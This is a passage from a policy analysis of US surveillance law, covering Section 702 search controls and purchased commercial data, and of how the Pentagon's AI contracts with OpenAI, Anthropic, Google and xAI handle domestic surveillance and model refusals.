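The federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) also reported in 2026 that the FBI's compliance was high and that the approval rules had helped reduce violations. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a fact sheet from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gives a compliance rate of 98.9 percent.

These rates cover only searches that the FBI identified as about Americans. The auditors work from logs supplied by the FBI and have no direct access to its databases. The inspector general relied on the auditors' findings and did not check individual searches. Reviews of 10,667 searches that agents had marked as not involving an American found 64 that did. Most such errors appear to be honest, but one employee deliberately mislabeled a search to avoid having to type a reason.

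In August 2024 the auditors found a larger gap. The FBI's main database had an "advanced filter" that let a user open a foreign target's communications, select a name from a list of people who had been in touch with that target, and see that person's messages. The software treated this as sorting results the user already had, so it didn't require a reason or a lawyer's approval, and it didn't log the selection as a search.

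After months of study, the National Security Division concluded that each selection was a separate search under the law. The FBI switched the tool off in early 2025 and later restored it with the usual prompts and logging. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued on March 18, records that the division lacked the historical data to determine whether the searches had been proper.

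The division thought that most of the searches probably met the search standard, because each only narrowed an earlier search. That reasoning is plausible but incomplete. An agent with good reason to look at a foreign target may have had no particular reason to single out an American who wrote to that target. The searches also bypassed the controls that Congress had just made compulsory.

At a Senate hearing on January 28, 2026, Klein (2026) cited the inspector general's findings as proof that the reforms were working and argued against requiring court orders. At the same hearing, Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, accepted that violations appeared to have fallen but said that the number of unlogged searches and their error rate were unknown.

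Goitein is right about the totals for 2024 and 2025, which are minimums. The missing searches matter much less for the evidence from 2021 and 2022, when logged searches fell by millions and auditors could link the improvement to particular changes. Without the logs, nobody can tell whether agents turned to the filter as ordinary searches became more laborious.

### The court and Congress in 2026

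The problem persisted a year later. On March 17, 2026, the FISA court approved Section 702 procedures for another year but objected to tools that agencies had built for analysts to process the raw messages, according to a *New York Times* report described by The American Prospect (2026). The opinion was classified, and the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) also relies on press reports. It says that the FBI had been using a second filter similar to the first, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and CIA had similar tools. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing the *Times*, reported that the ruling barred agencies from using such filters to examine the communications of particular people in contact with foreigners.

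If these reports are accurate, the agencies repeated a mistake that the Justice Department had identified only a year earlier. The court would also have learned of the problem in time to act on it, whereas it could do nothing about the first filter's past use.

The lasting problem is deciding what counts as a search. FISA defines a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" communications. On a narrow reading, an analyst who asks a language model to summarize a foreign target's mailbox has not run a US-person query, even if the answer describes an American's messages, so the request would not need a lawyer's approval or a typed reason. Patel's warning about language models is more credible because the filters, which used only a drop-down list, had already caused the same problem.

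Congress was meanwhile debating whether to renew Section 702, which was due to expire on April 20, 2026. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026) reported on April 17 that members who wanted a warrant requirement had blocked a longer renewal, and that Congress had instead extended the law by ten days. Congress later moved the deadline to June 12. Another short extension then failed with opposition from both parties, according to the Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026), and the law lapsed. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found that by mid-July lawmakers were in no apparent hurry to restore it. Collection was continuing under the March approval, which made restoring the law less urgent.

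During that debate, members of Congress and the public had little evidence to judge the program by. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank seeking FBI records of surveillance violations, wrote three days before the law expired that the bureau planned to release the first 128 pages on August 15. Cato also complained that Senator Ron Wyden had met resistance when he tried to get the March opinion released.

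The government's internal checks were also weakening. The FBI's audit office lost its assistant director in April 2025 and had more than a dozen vacancies. The 2024 act's requirement to audit every US-person query was set to expire by April 20, 2026. The inspector general had urged the National Security Division to keep reviewing every such query.

### What a vendor could copy

A vendor could most easily copy the default, by supplying a model that has no connection to databases containing Americans' information until a user deliberately adds one. The contract would need to lock in that setting, because an agency worried about missing a threat has the same reason to reverse it that the FBI had for its original choice. The vendor would also need to control how the model connects to the data, because an agency or integrator that builds the connection can set the default itself.

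Logging transfers just as well, provided the log covers the right events. The FBI logged what its software called a search but missed a filter that did the same job. A vendor should record every request to the model and every document the model retrieves, whatever the function is called. It should also test the controls regularly, because software can fail without anyone noticing. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a coding error in a November 2020 update stopped an FBI system from deleting some old e-mails and chats. The bureau kept about 72 million items too long, and its staff opened more than 130,000 items after they should have been deleted.

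A contract could require a typed reason and approval from the agency's lawyers before certain uses. The FBI's experience suggests that this would prevent many careless searches, especially large ones, and that the software should require the reason before it shows any results. But the lawyers approving these uses would still work for the agency, and a vendor's employees could replace them only if they had security clearances and the agency was willing to show them the facts of each case.

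A vendor would find the outside auditors harder to reproduce. The National Security Division's lawyers have sometimes discovered tools that cause problems by watching FBI staff use the database, and court rules require them to report any violation they find. A vendor has no such access or reporting line unless it negotiates for them.

The FISA court can withhold legal authority for surveillance, a power that no contract can give a vendor. The court used that power sparingly. It approved the FBI's procedures in 2022 despite the violations, but it had rejected them in 2018, and in February 2025 it found that the rules for a new collection program on drug trafficking did not adequately protect Americans. An agency that fails to satisfy the court has to change its procedures or appeal, because no other court can approve the collection, whereas an agency whose vendor refuses to renew a contract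 can buy a model from a competitor.

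## Purchased data and the meaning of lawful

The court-approved rules for Section 702 searches cover messages the government has intercepted. They do not apply to commercially available information, which is personal data, such as phone locations, that anyone can buy from a data broker. Intelligence agencies buy a large amount of this data without a warrant, including data about Americans, and regard the purchases as lawful. A contract that allows "any lawful use" of a model therefore allows the government to use the model on this data.

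### Carpenter and the agencies' reading of it

Courts long held that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for records they hand to a bank or a phone company. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a criminal case about phone company records of a suspect's movements. It held that seven days of such records can reveal so much about a person's life that the government needs a warrant to compel a company to disclose them. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), the Court extended that reasoning to location history covering even a short time. Patel explains in Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that a single trip can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally.

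In both cases the government had forced a company to hand over records. Agencies argue that they need no warrant when a company sells them records willingly. In a January 2021 memo to Congress, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's military intelligence service, pointed to a line in *Carpenter* stating that the opinion "does not consider other collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon spy agency buys US smartphone data without warrant, memo says*). According to Nextgov's *DIA Skips Warrants for U.S. Phone Location Data* (2021), the DIA also thought that the ruling covered the tracking of specific individuals and not data bought in bulk, which oddly would let an agency buy data on the movements of millions of people without the warrant it needs to track one.

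ODNI (2022), a report by advisers to the director of national intelligence, suggests several legal theories that might support the DIA, without endorsing any of them. One is that intelligence work is a "special need" outside *Carpenter*. Another is that the seller shares an interest in the data and can consent to its release, much as one housemate can let the police into a shared home. The consent theory is probably the better one, because it doesn't depend on how revealing the data is. But people usually choose their housemates, and most phone users have never heard of the broker selling their locations. *Carpenter* also depended on what the records reveal, which doesn't change when an agency buys them.

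No court had settled whether agencies need a warrant to buy location data when FedScoop covered Homeland Security's purchases. One critic it quoted blamed this partly on government secrecy and called the practice a "government credit card exception" to the warrant requirement. The intelligence agencies have avoided a firm position, but the ODNI advisers noted that they follow FISA's probable-cause provisions when they use that law to collect persistent location data. An agency therefore goes to a judge to collect a month of someone's movements under FISA, but not to buy similar data from a broker.

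### What the agencies have disclosed

According to its memo, the DIA paid another agency to buy location data from smartphones around the world. The data did not distinguish American locations from foreign ones, so the DIA picked out the points in the United States and put them in a separate database. Staff could search it only with approval from the agency's lawyers, compliance office and senior leaders, which they had received five times in two and a half years. That suggests restraint, though no court had required the procedure.

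Other buyers have disclosed less. Patel cites press reports that US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several military branches reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and sometimes includes people's browsing history.

The advisers' report became public in June 2023 after a privacy group's records request, according to EPIC's *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023). The advisers found that the intelligence agencies did not know how much data they were buying. An attempt in early 2021 to survey their purchases had not produced reliable results, so the advisers worked from samples. They warned that bought data could identify everyone who attended a protest. They also noticed that the agencies' own rules favor purchases.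 Staff must use the least intrusive method available, and the rules generally class buying public data as the least intrusive, even when a dataset covers millions of people and a wiretap would cover one.

In January 2024 Senator Ron Wyden revealed that the NSA was buying records of Americans' internet activity inside the United States. Such records can show, for example, that somebody contacted a suicide hotline. The Pentagon had told Wyden's office about the purchases in March 2021, but two months later it refused to let him publish the information, though it was unclassified. It relented only after Wyden blocked the nomination of a new NSA director, according to Wyden (2024).

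Wyden also argued that much of this data is illegal to sell. That month the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had acted against X-Mode, a broker whose data reached the US military through contractors. Wyden said the FTC's standard requires people to agree specifically to the sale of their data to "government contractors for national security purposes", and that he knew of no company that asked for such consent. If Wyden is right, the brokers are breaking the law on a large scale. But the FTC's case was against the seller and did not forbid agencies to buy such data.

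The Department of Homeland Security did break rules that applied to it as a buyer. Its inspector general found that Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Secret Service had bought phone location data without approved privacy impact assessments, which the E-Government Act of 2002 requires (DHS OIG, 2023). An agency writes its own assessment, explaining how a technology uses personal information, so it can comply with the act and keep buying. ICE nevertheless stopped buying the data, as FedScoop reported.

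More recent disclosures are broader but still limited. A 2025 intelligence bill in the U.S. House of Representatives included a requirement that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies avoid duplicate purchases of commercial data, which suggests that several of them buy it. In September 2026 the intelligence director's office published its first public report on these purchases, with statistics on how much sensitive data the agencies buy and some of what they spend. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) calls for law enforcement agencies to make similar disclosures.

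### The 2024 framework

ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) contains the main rules written specifically for these purchases. It adds requirements for "sensitive" data, which includes any purchased data likely to contain a substantial volume of information identifying Americans. Smaller amounts also count if they reveal details such as people's religion, health, politics or pattern of life.

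Before acquiring sensitive data, an agency must confirm that it has a legitimate need and legal authority, weigh the data's value against the risks to privacy, and get approval from its head, who may delegate the decision. The agency then decides which extra safeguards, if any, the data needs, such as written reasons and senior approval for searches aimed at Americans. Congress made similar controls mandatory for the FBI's Section 702 searches, but here they are optional. An agency can postpone the whole process in an emergency.

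Patel objects that the framework lets each agency decide what counts as a "substantial" volume and that it does not list location data as sensitive. The first objection is correct, but the second is a little unfair. The framework's definitions treat a phone's locations over an extended period as identifying information if an agency could link them to a person, so a large file of American phone locations should qualify. A bigger gap is that the framework covers only the intelligence agencies, which do not include Special Operations Command.

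The framework is a memorandum from the director of national intelligence, and any director can replace it without asking Congress or a court. Avril Haines issued the first version in May 2024 and later replaced it with the current one. In March 2026, ODNI's *Policies* page still listed the framework, with a notice that intelligence policies were under review for "compliance with Executive direction". The framework was still listed in July, and the September report on purchases summarized it, so it was apparently still in force.

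### What a language model adds

Agencies were combining datasets long before language models existed. ICE, for example, has used a Palantir tool called FALCON-SA to link government and commercial records. Such tools usually match records that share an identifier, such as a phone number, once analysts have sorted the information into categories. A language model can work directly from posts, reports and transcripts, and match records that share no identifier. Patel cites studies in which models connected pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in redacted interviews.

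An analyst can also start with a trait, such as being likely to join a protest against ICE, and ask a model which people in a dataset have it. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous authors who consulted an expert in national security law, argues that the labor such searches required used to be the main protection against them. Nobody could read a month of text messages to find the ones about a particular dissident, and a search for the dissident's name would miss every message that left it out, but a model can read them all.

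AI will also make mistakes. In one study Patel cites, five models overestimated the probability that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 percent. Newer models may estimate their accuracy better, but a model that profiles ten million people and gets 1 percent of them wrong still produces 100,000 false profiles. Some of the people wrongly profiled could end up on a watchlist that they have little chance of challenging.

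Models also complicate the word "collection". Under the ODNI framework, an agency collects data when it receives the data, but only "accesses" data that it views on a broker's servers without storing. Feldman (2026) points out in *The Collection Fallacy* that without clear guidance, an agency acquiring a commercial model could arguably have collected all the personal data in the model's training set. If a contract forbids only the "collection" of Americans' data, the parties could dispute whether it covers viewing data on a broker's servers or acquiring a model trained on personal data. It also may not cover the analysis of data that the agency already has.

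### A profile from three purchases

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence agency buys three datasets covering Pittsburgh, and a local nurse appears in all three. The first contains phone locations, with an advertising number for each phone instead of a name. The second is a marketing file of names, addresses, genders and birth dates. It contains no credit reports, which a separate statute covers. The third contains written answers to an opinion survey, labeled only with each person's gender, birth date and ZIP code.

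| Step | What the agency learns | Does a statute apply? |
|--|--|--|
| 1. Buy the phone locations | One phone spends its nights at a certain house and its days at a hospital | The Electronic Communications Privacy Act stops phone companies from volunteering such records to the government, but generally not brokers. The sale may break consumer law if users did not consent. |
| 2. Buy the marketing file and look up the house | The nurse's name, gender and birth date | No statute forbids the purchase or the match. The Privacy Act requires a public notice if the agency keeps files that it looks up by name. |
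| 3. Buy the survey and match it to the marketing file | The nurse's opinions on immigration | The same as step 2, but the Privacy Act also generally forbids keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. |
| 4. Ask a model to summarize everything about the nurse | The nurse went to a rally on Saturday and strongly opposes immigration raids | The same as step 3 |
| 5. Repeat this for every phone at the rally | A list of the people who attended, with their views | The same as step 3. No statute limits the number of people. |

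The matches are realistic. The *New York Times* obtained 50 billion location points from 12 million phones and began identifying the phones' owners within minutes. It also followed President Trump's movements through a Secret Service agent's phone. The survey match would work for most people too, since gender, birth date and ZIP code single out 63 percent of Americans, according to research cited in FAS's *Public Comment on Executive Branch Agency Handling of CAI containing PII*.

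FISA is missing from the table because its definition of electronic surveillance is largely based on the Fourth Amendment. If *Carpenter* does not cover data purchases, FISA probably doesn't either.

The Privacy Act is the only serious statutory obstacle, and its protections are weak. Its ban on keeping records of First Amendment activity has exceptions, including one for authorized law enforcement work, and the nurse could hardly complain about a record without knowing it existed. The Act requires an agency to publish a notice only if it looks people up by name or another identifier, so an agency that asks a model to find people by their opinions might argue that the duty does not apply.

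### Whether the law already forbids it

The Pentagon's chief technology officer has argued that AI contracts need no further restriction because law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. This argument has some merit, since Manual 5240.01 allows Pentagon intelligence staff to deliberately acquire information about US persons only if they reasonably believe that an authorized intelligence mission requires it. The ODNI advisers concluded that requirements of this kind rule out collection for domestic political purposes. If a dataset contains a lot of information about Americans, or especially sensitive information, the head of the agency or a delegate must also decide whether to allow the purchase.

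In the Pittsburgh example, these rules would stop an agency that wanted the list simply because its leaders disliked the rally. But if an analyst had grounds to think that a foreign government was funding the organizers, the agency could probably justify all five steps, because counterintelligence is an authorized mission. The manual requires staff to collect no more than they reasonably need, but only when the information is not publicly available. The Pentagon treats anything the public can buy as publicly available, so that limit would not protect the nurse.

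Patel, of the Brennan Center, argues that the Trump administration has made foreign connections easier to allege by designating foreign groups as terrorist organizations and ordering investigations of American groups' supposed foreign ties. In an earlier case of domestic surveillance, an Army intelligence program used about 1,500 agents during the Vietnam War to watch civil rights and antiwar groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. With purchased data and an AI model, an agency could now compile that many files without sending agents to watch people in person.

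The existing rules therefore restrict an agency's reasons for watching Americans much more than the number it may watch. According to Patel, the Pentagon does not count large-scale data purchases as mass domestic surveillance, which makes it easier to say that mass domestic surveillance is already illegal. In *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, says that no law prohibits buying huge amounts of data and having AI analyze it. In 2024, the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never took it up.

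The existing safeguards are mostly policies, which the executive branch can change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security, along with the framework that regulated how agencies used AI on their data, including purchased data. The replacement requires agencies to respect civil liberties and privacy law but does not explain how, and it leaves the detailed safeguards to a document due in September.

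Until Congress changes the law, a vendor that objects to the list in step 5 has to exclude it by contract. The clearest way is to mention purchased data explicitly, as OpenAI did in March 2026. However, Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* points out that OpenAI's clause covers only "deliberate" tracking.

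## What the AI contracts say about surveillance

OpenAI's clause on purchased data is part of a Pentagon agreement that is still mostly secret. OpenAI has published a few paragraphs of the agreement, journalists have described parts of competitors' deals, and a lawsuit has produced several hundred heavily redacted pages. These sources show roughly what each company asked for and got, but they don't define many of the important words.

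### From the 2025 prototypes to "any lawful use"

In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed an agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototype AI tools for the armed forces. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, all four contracts mention intelligence analysis as an area where the models could help. Tillipman reports that Anthropic says its Pentagon contracts have never included mass domestic surveillance as a use. Leaving a use out of a contract is weaker than forbidding it, but the difference mattered less before the Pentagon insisted on terms allowing any lawful use.

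Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, adopted that policy on January 9, 2026. His AI strategy memo for the Department of War (2026) ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, a period that ended on July 8. It also told the department to "utilize models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military ...". Tillipman thinks this sentence covers a model's filters and refusals as well as the vendor's written terms. If she is right, a vendor could accept the contract language and still fail to meet the memo's standard because its model refused a lawful request.

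The memo also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not found in a statute. The board probably can't waive Manual 5240.01 by itself, because changes to the manual need the attorney general's approval. But ordinary Pentagon policies have no such protection, so contract limits that depend on them are weak.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that the country can't put the military's rules "in the hands of one private company" (quoted in Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). His concern is fair because voters cannot remove a company's executives. However, the phrase "any lawful use" also covers uses that Congress has never considered, such as having a model profile everyone in a purchased dataset.

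### The limit Anthropic wanted

Purchased data was the biggest sticking point in Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon, according to press accounts collected in Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. The Pentagon wanted permission to collect and analyze commercial data on Americans in bulk, including their locations and web browsing. Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use its model, Claude, on classified material collected under FISA, but it wanted a legally binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on unclassified commercial data.

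Michael later wrote that Anthropic had tried to stop the Pentagon from using any "PUBLIC" database, and that this would have hurt military readiness. Both sides may have been describing the same demand, because the Pentagon counts anything the public can buy as publicly available. Without seeing the proposed wording, it is hard to tell whether Anthropic's ban would also have covered harmless uses, such as looking up a business in a commercial directory.

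A limit based on the type of data is relatively easy to check. If a log showed that somebody had connected Claude to a purchased file of American phone locations, that would be a breach whatever the user intended. But Anthropic's offer would have let the NSA use Claude to read Americans' messages collected under Section 702, subject to the FISA court's rules.

### OpenAI's first version

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on February 28, quotes a contract clause that lets the Pentagon use the company's system "for all lawful purposes". The contract requires intelligence staff who handle private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and other authorities, which already apply to them. It also bans using the system for domestic law enforcement, except where the law permits it.

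Only one sentence about surveillance might have gone further than existing law. It forbade "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information as consistent with these authorities". An OpenAI spokesperson said this meant nobody could use the system to collect or analyze Americans' data in a "bulk, open-ended, or generalized way".

Transformer objects that almost any constraint could mean monitoring is not "unconstrained", and that the Pentagon might not consider commercially available data "private". These objections would matter for the Defense Intelligence Agency's database of American phone locations, which staff needed senior approval to search. By OpenAI's account, the agency could not have a model analyze that database in bulk, but on the critics' reading it could, because the approval requirement is a constraint and the data is not private.

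The critics' reading fits the contract's wording better, and OpenAI's staff had trouble explaining where the contract banned the practice. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, first said the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyze purchased data at scale, although Pentagon agencies had been buying and using such data for years. She later conceded that OpenAI "can’t protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets", while maintaining that the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance.

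### The March amendment

After a public backlash, Sam Altman asked Michael to rework the contract, and on March 2 OpenAI published two more sentences. The first begins "Consistent with applicable laws", lists several, and provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US persons or US nationals. The second gives the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

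The parties had not formally signed the new language when Axios' *Scoop* reported it. In September OpenAI said its signed agreement banned mass domestic surveillance.

OpenAI says the amendment makes explicit that the Pentagon will not use the company's tools for domestic surveillance of US persons. This description omits the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". The table applies the disputed terms to uses that OpenAI has not publicly addressed, so the third column is inferred from the company's general description of the deal.

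| Term | Disputed use | If the limit is as broad as OpenAI says | If the critics are right |
|--|--|--|--|
| "Consistent with applicable laws" | A model follows Americans' phones through purchased location data | Forbidden | Allowed if Pentagon lawyers consider it lawful |
| "Intentionally" | A model summarizes a foreign target's mailbox, including an American's messages | Forbidden if the user could expect it | Allowed, because the American was not the target |
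| "Deliberate" | A model traces every phone at a rally to find one foreign agent | Forbidden | Allowed, because only the agent was the target |
| "Domestic surveillance" | A model compiles a dossier on an American from files the government already has | Forbidden | Allowed, because compiling files is not surveillance |
| No use by the NSA | Another military unit runs the model on messages the NSA collected | Forbidden if the aim was to keep the model away from NSA data | Allowed, because the NSA is not the user |
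| Law "as it exists today" | The Pentagon loosens its rules on Americans' data and uses the model under the new rules | Forbidden | Allowed, because the contract follows the current rules |

Tillipman says that "consistent with applicable laws" could either narrow the ban or reinforce it. She favors the narrower reading because the rest of the contract refers to laws that the Pentagon interprets. OpenAI has a good reply in the amendment's second sentence, which bans tracking people with purchased data. The Pentagon already considers it lawful to buy Americans' data, so this ban would do very little if it covered only illegal tracking. Courts usually try to avoid readings that make some of a contract's words pointless. The Pentagon would still be the first to decide what the clause allows.

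The word "intentionally" is a bigger problem. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, a former Pentagon official who worked on military AI called it a "get out of jail free card." Intelligence agencies have long distinguished between targeting Americans and picking up their messages while targeting foreigners. In 2013 James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Months later, leaked documents showed that it routinely collected such data.

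A court might be stricter than the critics expect. In 2011 Judge Bates treated the NSA's collection of domestic messages as intentional once the agency knew its equipment would inevitably collect them. But a contract could avoid the argument over intent by saying the ban covers foreseeable results. Tillipman suggests either defining domestic surveillance that way or requiring special handling whenever a model produces information about a particular American.

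The clause does not specify whether "deliberate" describes the act of tracking or the choice of target. In the rally example, the agency chose to trace every phone, so OpenAI has the stronger argument, but the agency could answer that it was looking for only one foreigner.

The contract's published language also doesn't define "surveillance", "tracking" or "monitoring". Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubts that the Pentagon would describe compiling dossiers from federal and commercial databases as surveillance. Carson has an interest in the debate because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. But his example is difficult for OpenAI, because tracking and monitoring suggest following someone over time, while a model can write a profile from old records in a single step.

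The amendment has some advantages over the February text. It covers the "use" of purchased information, so an agency could not avoid the ban just by saying that it had bought the data earlier. It also introduces purchased data with the word "including", so the ban could cover other sources, such as tax records or public social media posts.

The amendment is less clear about whom it protects. A foreign student living in Ohio is neither a US person nor a US national, so the amendment would not prevent the Pentagon from monitoring the student. An American working in Berlin is a US person, but watching someone in Berlin may not be "domestic" surveillance. The amendment's second sentence omits the word "domestic", which supports protecting the American in Berlin, but that sentence only explains a ban that includes the word.

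### The NSA and the promise to freeze the law

OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, will not use OpenAI's services under this deal. That promise does not appear in the contract language OpenAI published. Carson said he did not believe the promise was in the contract, because excluding those agencies would keep the model out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said OpenAI could settle such doubts only by releasing the contract.

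The exclusion may also be easy to remove. OpenAI says on its website that serving these agencies would require "a new agreement", while Altman described "a follow-on modification to our contract". The parties had just agreed on new surveillance language within days, so a modification could be quick. Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place.

Even a binding exclusion would not cover some of the Pentagon's data buyers. US Special Operations Command, for example, is not an intelligence agency, so OpenAI would have to rely on the ban on deliberate tracking to stop the command from running the model on purchased data.

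OpenAI also says that its contract refers to surveillance laws and policies "as they exist today", and that the Pentagon must therefore keep following the current standards even if the government later weakens them. This protection would be valuable if it held up, but the published clauses give a date for only one policy, a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. They mention FISA and Executive Order 12333 without saying which version applies, and they refer to "applicable" Pentagon directives, which could easily mean whichever directives are in force at the time.

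The unpublished parts of the contract may contain a clause that ties its limits to the law as of a fixed date. If they don't, the Pentagon could argue that the limits change whenever its own rules do. Even such a clause wouldn't settle who interprets the text, and the government could adopt a more permissive interpretation of the same wording. According to CNBC, cited by The Intercept, Altman told employees that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used OpenAI's technology under the contract.

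The Pentagon ended its talks with Anthropic over purchased data on a Friday, yet by the following Monday it had accepted language about purchased data from OpenAI. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new clause showed that the dispute "was never about ‘mass surveillance’ in the first place", and accused Anthropic of pursuing personal vendettas. Tillipman's explanation is more convincing. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit bans that it could enforce itself, whereas OpenAI accepted similar limits that the government would interpret. The Pentagon may also have thought that a ban on "deliberate" tracking would allow more than a ban on using the data at all. The backlash gave both sides a reason to settle quickly.

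### What the released contracts contain

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages through a public records lawsuit, with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and reported on them in September 2026. They cover the four July 2025 agreements and later amendments. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.)

The February 27 version of OpenAI's contract, which covers classified networks, has a section called "System Oversight" that the government blacked out entirely. The section could contain or restrict the right OpenAI says it has to run its own classifiers and verify that nobody crosses its red lines. A readable passage allows OpenAI engineers to work in military commands to help staff use the system, which is different from monitoring how staff use it.

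None of the released documents from Google or xAI has an oversight section. These documents mostly concern earlier prototype work, whereas OpenAI's contract is a classified one. The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on Google's and xAI's classified deployments, so the lack of an oversight section does not yet show that the two companies negotiated weaker oversight.

The records also led to a dispute over how often OpenAI's models may refuse a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a contract document, P00003, that required OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". If OpenAI had agreed to this, its promise to keep control of the safety stack would have meant much less, because the Pentagon could have treated frequent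 refusals as a failure to deliver.

OpenAI says it never agreed to the phrase. By its account, the Pentagon proposed the language in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the Pentagon removed it before the two signed the contract. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

Several facts suggest otherwise. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. Another document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicated that OpenAI had accepted a version of P00003 that day. When The Intercept asked about the clause, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed it was in the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that confirmation, and later said the document was not the final version. The lawyer promised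 to provide the correct one but gave no date.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible. Contract drafts often keep the same number during negotiations, and a records office could send out the wrong file. The signed page from February 6 does not prove which draft OpenAI accepted. But the February 27 contract has a section with the same heading, about testing and refining mission models, and the government blacked out its text. Releasing that text would do more to settle the matter than another denial. In both accounts, the Pentagon asked for a model that would seldom refuse.

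### Google and xAI

xAI reached a deal for classified systems before OpenAI did. It accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic had rejected, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). A contract with only that standard would leave xAI with no contractual objection to lawful surveillance of Americans, including the analysis of purchased data.

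Google followed in late April by amending its existing Pentagon contract. Tom's Hardware reports that the amendment permits use of Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The Jerusalem Post carried a report, which Reuters could not verify, that the parties also agree the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for, domestic mass surveillance". The same sentence mentions autonomous weapons and ends with "without appropriate human oversight and control".

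That wording is weaker than OpenAI's amendment in several ways. "Should not" usually expresses a recommendation, whereas "shall not" would create a duty. The clause covers only "mass" surveillance and doesn't specify how many people that involves. The closing words about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If they do, the Pentagon could use Gemini to profile everyone at a rally as long as an officer supervised.

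Google's public statement has the same ambiguity. A spokesperson quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* said that Google still opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". The reported contract also denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making" and requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Google's clause may have some value as a statement of shared expectations, but Google would find it hard to base a refusal on it.

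### The June memorandum

In June 2026 President Trump extended part of this approach to all national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells them to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on or prevent them from using it. Companies also must not be able to make material changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor that wanted to add a new filter against surveillance might therefore need permission from the agency it was trying to restrain.

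The memorandum forbids agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* presents this as a restriction that the administration's earlier AI directives lacked. But the ban covers only surveillance that is already illegal or unauthorized, and the memorandum creates no right that a company or a citizen could enforce in court.

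The directive poses a greater risk to vendors than to agencies. It requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including subcontractors. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year if national security requires it. A company that kept blocking lawful uses could lose its business with all national security agencies, even if one of them was satisfied with the company's terms.

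### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has been writing its own standard AI clause. The clause matters for surveillance because civilian agencies such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement have also bought and analyzed data about Americans.

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), would have given the government a license to use a vendor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also said the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Vendors would not have had to retrain their models, so refusals learned in training might have survived. But filters that enforced a usage policy would have been hard to keep.

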